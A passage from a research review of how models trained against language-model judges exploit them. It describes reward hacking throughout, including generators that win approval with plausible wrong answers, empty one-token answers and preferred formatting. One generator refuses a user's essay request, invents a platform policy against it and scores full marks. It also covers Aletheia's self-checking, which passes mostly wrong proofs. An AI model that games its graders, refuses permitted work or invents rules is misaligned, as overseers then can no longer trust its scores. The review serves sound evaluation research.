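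Training against a language-model judge can also make answers improve and then get worse. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on a judge's checklist scores kept improving on those scores, while its scores from a stronger judge in another model family rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in direct preference training, the family of methods that Zhou used.

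Selection by a judge sometimes works. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judges picked the best of several responses to open-ended questions, and GPT-OSS-120B graded the winners. The winners' average lead over a single response grew from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 points with 40. The grader and judges may have favoured some of the same qualities, especially as one of the two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, is from the same model family as the grader. But the grader took no part in the selection, and the gain was still growing at 40 candidates, so the generator presumably wrote some clearly better responses that the judges could recognise.

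### Why other judges accepted the same errors

Zhou gave Qwen3-4B's answers to judges from other model families, which had played no part in the training. The share of wrong answers that Llama-3.1-8B accepted rose from 48% before training to 57% after, and Gemma-3-12B's share rose from 76% to 92%. This suggests that Qwen3-4B had not merely learned a quirk of its own judging. Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the generator's own family, accepted 77% after training.

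Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma to all accept an answer did not help much. The panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run, and 65% on average over three runs. In the 55% run, the strictest judge alone accepted 57%, so the other two rejected almost none of the wrong answers it had accepted. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 47%. The panel therefore failed mainly because each judge accepted so many wrong answers, and to a lesser extent because their errors overlapped.

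Training the generator against the whole panel, with all three judges required to approve an answer, raised the share of wrong answers that passed from 41% to 73% without changing accuracy. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, also accepted more of the wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%. Training a Qwen generator against a Llama judge also left a gap of 40 points.

Zhou explains these results with a model of shared plausibility, in which each judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer but the judges otherwise decide independently. Suppose each judge accepts 80% of plausible wrong answers and 20% of implausible ones, and half of the wrong answers are plausible. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If three judges were fully independent, all three would accept 12.5% of wrong answers, but in this model they accept (0.8³ + 0.2³)/2, or 26%. If the generator learns to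 write only plausible wrong answers, this rises to 51%. If it learns to write wrong answers that each judge accepts 95% of the time, it rises to 86%.

The same thing happens under a majority vote, an average or any other rule in which an extra vote in favour never causes a rejection. Such a rule accepts every answer that all the judges accept, so its acceptance rate approaches 100% as theirs do. The argument assumes that all the judges respond to the same kind of plausibility, that the generator can raise it without becoming correct, and that every judge will accept almost any answer that is plausible enough. Real judges meet these assumptions only approximately. The correlations between the three judges' verdicts on wrong answers were between 0.29 and 0.38, so each judge also responded to things that the others did not.

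The last of these assumptions fails when a judge runs the code, because a program that returns the wrong output for a test fails that test however convincing it looks. This protects the search only if a failed test is enough to reject the program. Otherwise, several language models could outvote the judge that runs the code. The protection also depends on the quality of the tests, and GenProg's patches showed how many incorrect programs can pass a weak test suite.

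### How much a different family helps

Even without any optimisation, language models overlap a great deal in their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven families label how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their labels with the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For *k* judges with an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

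k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

which comes to 2.18 for the nine judges. More judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was 72.0% accurate and its best member 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. Some of those errors may be reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed.

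For a pair of judges, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two causes of shared errors. If the judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two judges each accept 25% of false claims and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36, then 13.0% of false claims get past both. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 11.1%. Leaving ρ at 0.36 but lowering each judge's false acceptance rate to 20% reduces it to 9.8%. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore help more than using a judge from a different model family.

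Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit in their own data from pairing models from different families. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a claim was true from the internal activations of 15 open models. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the joint acceptance rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

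*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for outside judges. The study tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured a judge's usefulness by its verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy. Gains were largest when the judge came from a different model family than the generator and smallest when a model judged its own answers. Judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's. Gains were also larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

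These results are compatible with Zhou's because Lu and colleagues did not train their generators to win a judge's approval. In Zhou's experiment, the verifier gain was about 7 points before training (28% minus 21%). After training it was at most about 1 point, because even if the judge had accepted every correct answer, only 20 of every 94 answers it accepted would have been correct.

As in the panels that Pombal and colleagues tested, a judge's skill could matter more than its family. When Zhou had other judges select from the 16 programs by Qwen3-1.7B, the gap was 0.522 with Gemma-3-12B but 0.378 with Qwen3-8B, which belongs to the generator's family. The judge's instructions also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B rejected so many correct programs under a strict prompt that its gap was −0.106, but its gap on the same programs rose to 0.722 with a more lenient prompt.

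Agreement between model judges can be misleading even when no answers have been optimised for their approval. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of answers in Indian languages. On two subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% as strong as people's agreement with one another. On a criterion that raters could verify, the figure was 88%. Adding more judges brought the average rating closer to the judges' shared opinion, not to the human one.

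### Making the judge commit to an answer first

Zhou first told the judge to work out the answer itself and to reject the candidate if it was unsure. The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, apparently because it could see the candidate while it worked. Zhou then made the judge write down its own final answer before comparing it with the candidate's, and accepted the candidate only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, although the candidate was visible throughout. The judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time.

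The remedy also worked when the judge never saw the candidate and a separate comparison decided the verdict. On all 1,319 test questions, this version accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. When used as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. The remedy stopped the generator from being rewarded for wrong answers, but accuracy again stayed flat.

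A simple bound explains why it works. If the judge reaches its answer without being influenced by the candidate, it can accept a wrong candidate only when its own answer is also wrong. Therefore

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − s,

where *s* is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the generator got wrong. With Zhou's figure of 0.93 for the judge's accuracy, the limit is 7%. The actual rate was lower because the judge has to make not just any mistake but the same one as the candidate. The bound also gives a test of independence. A judge that accepts 71.9% of wrong answers when the limit is 7% must be taking its answer from the candidate.

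The bound offers little protection if the judge cannot solve the problem. When Qwen3-8B judged 16 programs per problem, committing to its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227. With Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, committing first raised the gap from 0.588 to 0.637. A judge with 14 billion parameters did no better than the one with 8 billion. Because two correct programs can look completely different, the judge also had to decide whether the candidate agreed with its own solution, which it can also get wrong.

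### When the judge and the generator make the same mistake

Suppose a judge answers 930 of 1,000 questions correctly and a generator answers 800 correctly. If the judge's 70 mistakes are spread evenly, 14 of them fall on the 200 questions the generator got wrong. If the judge gives the same wrong answer as the generator on one in five of those 14, it accepts about 3 of the 200 wrong candidates, or 1.4%. But if the generator gives the same wrong answer as the judge on all 70 questions the judge got wrong, the judge accepts 70 of the 200, or 35%.

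The bound still holds in the second case, but only with the right value of *s*. The judge is 93% accurate overall but only 65% accurate on the 200 questions that matter, so anyone who uses the overall figure will expect a false-positive rate of at most 7% and get 35%. Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection. The main experiment was unlikely to reveal this because its generator was wrong about 80% of the time. Even if all 70 of the judge's mistakes had coincided with the generator's, the judge would have accepted only 70 of 800 wrong answers, or 9%.

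Across all 1,000 questions, the judge can accept at most 70 wrong answers, one for each question it gets wrong. On those questions, a candidate passes only if it gives the same wrong answer as the judge. A longer search gets closer to the limit of 70 because each extra draw is another chance to produce that answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Such matches are more likely on multiple-choice questions, which have only a few wrong options.

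In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tested the remedy in a search with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short Python programs, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them through a widely used evaluation tool. Half of each program's score came from the judge and half from unit tests. The search produced 12 batches of eight programs, and the best two in each batch were the starting point for the next. Gozel counted a program as fooling the evaluator if it scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests.

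One task was to merge overlapping intervals of whole numbers. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs fooled the judge. They merged intervals such as 1–2 and 3–4, which do not touch. The judge described the faulty line accurately and cited it as a reason for full marks. When the judge had to commit to its own solution first, no program fooled it in either run.

On the other task that showed a gap, parsing written durations, the remedy increased the number of programs that fooled the evaluator, from 37 and 41 in the two runs to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed durations and passed only two-thirds of the hidden tests. In one run, the final programs got exactly the same score on those tests as the judge's solution, while the evaluator scored them at 0.99. The search had apparently reproduced the judge's mistake. In the other run, the final programs were almost entirely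 correct.

Gozel recommends asking the judge to solve the task a few times before the search and checking its solutions against hidden tests. Opus 4.8 never solved the duration task in three attempts, so this check correctly predicted the trouble there. It solved the interval task only once in three attempts, so the perfect result on that task may have been partly luck, because the judge commits to one solution per run and a wrong one could have misled the whole search. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task every time, and only 4 of 96 programs fooled it even without the remedy. This suggests choosing a judge by its record on the task rather than its general ability.

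These results come from four small tasks, two of which the generator solved too easily to show any gap. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and so has a commercial interest in finding them unreliable. However, Gozel has published the test suites and the record of every candidate for others to check.

### Larger models and harder conditions

Zhou's main result depends on making the generator answer in a short fixed format with its reasoning switched off. These restrictions cut its accuracy on school arithmetic problems from about 93% to about 20%. At 93%, the gap between approval and accuracy could not have exceeded 7 points. The programming experiment allowed full reasoning and still produced a large gap, so the restrictions are not essential, but the problems have to be hard for the generator.

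The inflation also does not occur in every run. Zhou repeated the training five times with Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge. In three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 65% to between 81% and 86%, with no real change in accuracy. In the other two, it did not rise. Committing first prevented inflation in all three Gemma runs where Zhou tried it, but one of them used a seed that had shown no inflation with the ordinary judge. The committing judge in those runs was Qwen3-4B, which could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary Gemma judge had a limit of 256. Some of the committing judge's advantage may have come from the different model and the higher token limit.

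Zhou's models had at most 14 billion parameters, but the same problem appears in larger ones. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three frontier models from different companies then rechecked the results. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the scores it gave rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. Among the medical criteria that the judge newly marked as met, the share that all three panel models rejected grew from 39% to 65%. Generators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

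A better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made a large difference. The panel rejected only 15% to 21% of newly met medical criteria, with no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with this judge was still improving when training ended, while the one trained with GPT-4o-mini had lost a quarter of its gain. But when Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges for an overall verdict without the list of criteria, the judges preferred the untrained model to the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the list mostly rewarded completeness.

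The method of committing to an answer first is hard to apply to questions like these, because two good answers may have little in common. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) shows how a single reference answer can mislead a judge in such cases. A reference answer helped judges with questions that had one correct answer. For news summaries, giving the judge the original article made its complaints about errors more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. A judge that commits to its own summary might similarly reject good candidates for being different. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a list of criteria or a set of runnable tests instead, but leaves this for future work.

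## Formats and stock phrases that win a grader's approval

Zhou's generators won approval with plausible wrong answers. A grader can also respond to features unrelated to whether an answer is right. Su discovered this by accident (*When the Judge Gets Played*, 2026). During training, a small model's score on a test of factual questions rose from about 5% to about 95% because the model had learned to format its answers in a way the grader rewarded, not because it had learned new facts.

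### One run in sixteen

Su wanted to train models to decline unanswerable questions without getting worse at maths and general knowledge. Su trained each of four base models with each of four reward mixtures, for a total of 16 runs. Code checked the maths answers. GPT-4o graded the answers to HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, by comparing them with reference answers. It also graded answers to SimpleQA, a separate test whose questions were not used in training.

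Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. In the other, Qwen3-4B was trained only on HotpotQA. Its SimpleQA score stayed near 5% for about 400 steps and then rose to about 95% within a few hundred more, while its HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to about 95%.

A sudden jump on questions outside the training set looked suspicious, so Su searched the answers for the reference answer or its main words. In a sample of 150 SimpleQA answers from the end of training, GPT-4o had accepted 47, and 40 of those did not contain the reference answer. Only 10 of the 150 answers (6.7%) contained it, compared with 12 (8.0%) before training. Su does not explain why GPT-4o accepted only 31% of this sample, far below the 95% on the training curve. Matching words is a rough test, but for the untrained model, only one of the eight answers GPT-4o accepted failed it.

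The trained model wrote longer answers with headers, bold text and bullet points. On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers had headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a section of invented background. When GPT-4o graded the same answers five times, at least 95% of them got the same grade every time, so random sampling doesn't explain its approval of this style.

Su then asked GPT-4o to add structure to other models' answers without changing their content. This raised their SimpleQA scores by 11 to 12 points. The model that had already learned the style gained 10 points on SimpleQA but lost 4 on HotpotQA. When a different model did the reformatting, the model that had learned the style lost points on both. Su doesn't report checking whether the reformatted answers kept their original content, so some of the gains may be real corrections.

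Su doesn't explain why the other 15 runs were unaffected. Four rewarded only maths, so GPT-4o's bias toward certain formatting could not affect them. In eight more, HotpotQA made up less than half of the training. The remaining three used the same reward as the affected run but different base models. Chance may explain those three, because a model has to produce the winning style occasionally before training can reinforce it, and the affected run took 400 steps to get there.

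GPT-4o had been grading with a long set of instructions that included worked examples. Su replaced them with a five-line instruction to check whether the answer means the same as the reference, and has not seen the problem again in many later runs. The old instructions failed in one of the 12 training runs that used them. At that rate, it would take about 35 runs for the chance of seeing no failures by luck to fall below 5%, and Su does not say how many later runs there were.

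### Empty answers marked correct

A judge model can approve an answer that has no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B was trained using the judgments of a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, which was given each question, the candidate answer and the reference answer and had to decide whether the final answers matched. The candidates shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the researchers tested the trained model on 5,000 other questions, 94% of its answers were the same short phrase, which introduced reasoning but gave none. The judge marked about 90% of the model's answers correct.

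Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty answers to a range of graders on five sets of questions. Some were just punctuation or a blank, and others introduced a solution without providing one. Every acceptance was therefore an error:

| Grader | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one answer on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
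| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a grader | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, also trained on truncated answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A reference answer does not make a judge an exact check if a language model still makes the comparison. Zhou's bound implies that a judge given the correct answer accepts no wrong ones, but it assumes that the judge can tell whether two answers match. These judges often failed to detect that there was no answer to compare with the reference.

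Larger graders were not consistently less easily fooled. Among seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had the best balance of few false positives and accurate grading, and the false-positive rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the problem themselves and then compare their own solution with the reference answer, ignoring the candidate.

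One result supports this suspicion. Removing the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter model's false-positive rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning questions, where a grader often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts was less dependable. It lowered the larger Qwen model's overall rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the smaller one's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

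### Training a grader on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues tried to remove the fault by training graders on examples of it. They started with an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the questions. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually just restates the task, and labelled it wrong. None of the ten test answers appeared in this training data.

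The two graders trained this way, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, accepted 0.1% and 0.8% of the empty answers. They did not become too strict with real answers. The smaller grader's agreement with people was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.91 for the version trained without truncated answers.

Most of the improvement, however, came from training on the original 160,000 ordinary grading examples. That alone cut the smaller model's average from 12.6% to 1.1%, even though the labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, one of the most easily fooled graders. The truncated answers helped mainly with open-ended reasoning questions, where they lowered the rate from 5.2% to 0.7%.

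These tests used a fixed list of answers, but a search keeps looking for new ones. Each time Nguyen and colleagues retrained their digit classifier on fooling images, their evolutionary algorithm looked for new images that would fool it. Li, Wu and Liu later found that other short sequences, which a model could plausibly produce in training, still turn many correct rejections into acceptances.

### Strict code and lenient models

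Code can also compare a final answer with a reference, but it tends to make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used programs that grade maths answers by fixed rules. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and only 78% on the hardest set. No list of rules covers every way to write an answer, so a program may fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours". The programs also missed more correct answers when a stronger model generated them.

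A grader can waste a good candidate by rejecting a correct answer, or give the search something to exploit by accepting an empty one. Huang and colleagues tried to avoid the first error by having a small language model recheck answers that the grading code had rejected. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks when trained with this combined grader, and 55.0% when trained with the code alone.

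They then trained the small model to grade better, and it did so on fixed answers. Among those the code had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But it failed as a reward in training. After about 450 iterations, the reward surged while GPT-4o's grades for the same generator did not, and those grades later fell steeply. The generator had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long run of gibberish. Its best version averaged 55.6%, hardly better than with code alone.

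The strict code check could not prevent this, because an answer passed if either grader accepted it. GPT-4o sometimes accepts empty answers too, but it still exposed the exploit, probably because the generator was not rewarded for satisfying it. The untrained small model had also been easy to fool in separate tests, but no generator exploited it during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their generators were too weak to find the exploit, so a grader that has not yet been exploited may still be vulnerable.

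They recommend grading with code wherever it recognises enough of the correct answers, and otherwise using a grader trained to give only a verdict. One such grader, xVerify, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's average reward throughout training. They attribute this to the bare verdict, since a grader that first writes out its reasoning gives the candidate more opportunities to steer it. But a bare verdict is not enough, since the general-purpose judges that Zhao and colleagues tested also had to answer just yes or no and could still be fooled. The most robust graders in both studies were trained specifically to grade and gave only a verdict.

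The instructions and questions evidently matter too. Qwen2.5-72B accepted about 1% of the trick answers in the tests by Huang and colleagues, but 67% of the empty answers in the other study. A grader's record under one prompt may be a poor guide to its behaviour under another.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Many requests have no reference answer, so a judge has to score responses without one. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a judge is harder to exploit when it reasons before scoring. As Gao and colleagues had done with reward models, they used one strong model, here gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. This "gold-standard" judge scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores. Some of the small judges gave only a score, while others also learned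 from the large judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring.

The researchers then trained three generators against the small judges and had the gold-standard judge score their responses to 1,000 new requests. Against judges that gave only a score, every generator eventually earned nearly full marks from its own judge while its gold-standard score collapsed. Larger judges only delayed this. Against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard score kept rising too, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

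This result would have looked like a clear success for reasoning if nobody had read the responses. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, a generator based on Llama-3.1-8B refused, citing a platform policy against such essays. After marking the end of its response, it added a note praising the refusal and made up a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The gold-standard judge treated the policy as real and gave the refusal 9 out of 9. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of this generator's responses and found the same strategy throughout.

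The judge's instructions already contained rules against manipulation, because the team had seen similar tricks in early experiments. Adding rules aimed at this particular trick did not help.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a different OpenAI model that judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard by comparing a model's responses with those of a reference model. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama generator's responses about 90% of the time, which placed this small model above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. The generator scored only 39% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. A second generator, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, nearly matched o3 on both parts. It added requirements to the user's request that its own response met and its rival's did not, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own. The generators based on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B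 did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so the trick does not emerge in every run.

A judge's accuracy on fixed responses did not predict any of this. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard slightly less than a 14-billion-parameter score-only judge did (85.9 against 87.8 on a 100-point scale). Giving the larger judge detailed criteria raised its agreement to 89.7, but generators still exploited it in ways that the gold-standard judge marked down.

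The exploit probably carried over to the gold-standard judge because the small reasoning judges had learned from that judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the scores alone, the generators fooled only the small judges, and the gold-standard score revealed the exploit. A judge that has learned to reason like the hidden check may share its weaknesses, in which case the check cannot reveal exploits of the judge. However, GPT-4.1 has the weakness too, although it played no part in training the small judges. It may share the weakness with the gold-standard judge because OpenAI made both models.

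### Searching for a judge's biases before using it

All these exploits came to light after a generator had found them. An audit looks for them earlier, and the simplest kind tests a judge for known biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 biases and found that even strong judges were susceptible to several. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested nine models on factual questions while adding four kinds of distraction, such as a claim that most people prefer a certain option. Every model scored below 91% accuracy under at least one kind, and having another model from the same family check the verdicts recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

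A fixed list cannot reveal a bias that nobody has thought of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, therefore search for biases with an evolutionary loop in which each candidate is a description of a possible bias. A language model reads sample responses with their rewards and suggests features that seem to raise the reward. To test a feature, another model makes a minimal edit to each response, so that one version has the feature and the other lacks it. The strength of the bias is

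R(A) = average of (reward with feature A − reward without it).

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also chooses the better response in each pair. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the reward on average but Claude prefers the version with it less than half the time. The search keeps the features that come closest to satisfying both conditions and prompts a language model for variations of them.

The researchers applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which then led a major benchmark of reward models. One line of descent began with a single sample response that contained a typing error:

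| Feature proposed | Effect on reward | Share of pairs in which Claude preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two guesses were wrong, but they led to a real bias that few people would have thought to test for. The bias appeared for many, but not all, kinds of conversational request. The reward model also gave higher rewards to responses with details about events that never happened. Adding these details raised the reward by 2.52, but Claude preferred the embellished version only 16% of the time.

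Like any search, this one can select lucky or misleading candidates. The minimal edits might also change other features of the response, so in the later stages the researchers used rewriting models from three companies. They then tested the surviving features on prompts the search had not used. The 17 candidate biases came from 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of them held up. Wang and colleagues also found that several rounds of revision uncovered more biases than proposing the same number of ideas at once, but they ran each version only once.

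When researchers planted known biases in a reward model, the first round of suggestions was most likely to include a feature that some sample responses had and others lacked. This kind of audit might well have caught GPT-4o's bias toward headers and bullet points, which many models use some of the time. It would have been less likely to catch the invented policy, which a generator found only after hundreds of training steps.

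Developers can use an audit's findings to repair the judge. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six such biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language, and retrained three reward models on examples designed to counter them. All three models improved on two bias tests and largely kept their general accuracy.

An audit that relies on disagreement between two models cannot find a bias they share. If Claude had also favoured triple spaces, the search would have discarded them as harmless. Shared biases are likely if developers train or choose their judges using similar data, and *UNMASK* (2026) found superficial patterns in the benchmark that Skywork-V2-8B led. In the benchmark's maths problems, a teacher-like opening predicted the preferred answer better than correctness did. In its factual questions, headers helped predict the preferred answer.

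## Aletheia: proofs written and checked by one model

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, which no fixed program can grade, so a search for such proofs needs a judge. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system in which one model, Gemini Deep Think, both writes and checks the proofs. When the team ran it on 700 open problems, 212 answers passed the model's check. Mathematicians could grade 200 of these, and found more than two-thirds of them wrong.

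### Draft, check and revise

Aletheia has three parts, each made of calls to a Gemini model: a generator that drafts a solution, a verifier that judges it, and a reviser that fixes it if needed. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, a news summary, describes three possible verdicts: if the verifier approves the draft, the search ends; if the draft needs fixes, the reviser rewrites it and returns it to the verifier; and if the draft is critically flawed, the generator starts again. Aletheia gives up when the search reaches a preset limit.

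The system can also search the web, which makes it less likely to invent references but does not stop it from misusing real ones. In one answer, it cited a 1976 paper for a "classical result" that the paper does not contain.

The verifier and the generator run on the same underlying model but receive different inputs. A reasoning model produces a long train of thought before its final answer, and the verifier receives only the answer. Feng and colleagues found that the model then identifies flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest that training may encourage a model to guess or bluff when it has to produce an answer, or that a long train of thought arguing for a wrong step may raise the probability the model assigns to that step. The second explanation fits the essay experiment, in which GPT-3.5 overrated drafts when given their history but not when given each draft alone.

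Separating the checking from the writing improved results on problems that people graded. On 30 olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored 93%, more than Deep Think alone achieved with any amount of computation tested. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, but more than 82% of those answers were correct. However, a fresh reading cannot catch a false step that the model would accept in any context.

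### The run on 700 Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), "open" on this site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open:

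| Outcome | Number | Share of graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 | |
| Answers too ambiguous to grade | 12 | |
| Answers that mathematicians graded | 200 | 100% |
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not under the intended meaning | 50 | 25% |
| Correct under the intended meaning | 13 | 6.5% |

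The check reduced the number of answers the mathematicians had to read from 700 to 212, but fewer than a third of the answers that passed were even technically correct.

Even a fairly strict verifier can pass wrong proofs for many problems if the generator gets repeated attempts. Aletheia found no technically correct proof for 637 of the problems, counting the ambiguous cases, yet it returned a wrong one for at least 137 of them, or 22%. If a verifier wrongly passes 3% of invalid drafts, and the generator writes eight independent drafts for a problem it cannot solve, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.97⁸, also 22%. Revised drafts may be more likely to pass than independent ones, because the reviser can remove whatever the verifier objected to without repairing the proof.

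Of the 13 answers that were correct as intended, five only identified a published solution. The first version of the study counted five new results, but Feng and colleagues later cut this to four because one was already in the literature. Their experts judged that none of the four would make a research paper on its own.

Deep Think alone solved 8 of the 13 problems with about twice the computation. The comparison favours Aletheia, because the 13 are the problems it had solved. Aletheia had identified published solutions to four of the five problems that Deep Think missed, so its advantage may come as much from literature search as from the verifier.

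### Correct answers to unintended questions

Feng and colleagues observed that when a question is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to choose the interpretation that is easiest to answer, even if an expert would see immediately that nobody meant it. They compare this to specification gaming. However, they did not measure how often Aletheia chose a harder interpretation.

Selection could explain much of the pattern without any such tendency. Suppose Aletheia misread 70 of the 700 questions in a way that made them easy, and could prove 70% of the easy versions but only 2% of the other 630 problems. It would then give 49 correct answers to unintended questions and about 13 to intended ones, almost exactly the observed numbers. Misreadings that make a problem harder rarely lead to a proof, so few would appear among the correct answers.

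*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, excluded a version of Vaught's conjecture because its wording permits a trivial solution. This version says that the number of different countable structures that can satisfy a given theory is either at most countably infinite or equal to the number of real numbers. It cannot be larger than the number of real numbers, and the continuum hypothesis says that no size of infinity lies between the two. Anyone who assumes that hypothesis can therefore prove this version in one line, without learning anything about the structures. A verifier that only checked whether each step followed from the last would not detect this flaw in the wording.

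Aletheia's answer to Erdős problem 75 shows how hard such a fault can be to find. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give joined points different colours. The problem asks for a graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity. For every ε > 0, each sufficiently large finite part with n points must still contain more than n^(1−ε) points with no lines between them.

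Aletheia started from a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem provides a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any part that needs k colours, for k of at least 3, has at least 2^(2^(k−3)) points. A part with n points therefore needs at most log₂(log₂ n) + 3 colours. The points of its most common colour have no lines between them, and there are at least

n / (log₂(log₂ n) + 3)

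of them. For 65,536 points, this means at most 7 colours and at least 9,363 unconnected points. The divisor grows so slowly that the result eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for any ε, as the problem requires.

The proof is correct, but the intended problem also requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ points, and the theorem as Aletheia quoted it sets no such limit. Bloom's site had copied the problem accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left out the condition. Feng and colleagues discovered the omission only after consulting outside experts, so it would be unfair to blame the system for missing it.

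More often, the problem was a technical term with several accepted meanings, such as "convolution". Bloom's site states which definitions it uses, but nobody had given them to Aletheia, so the prompt was mostly at fault. The verifier didn't have the definitions either, and as a copy of the same model it was likely to interpret the terms the same way.

### An invalid proof that passed every check

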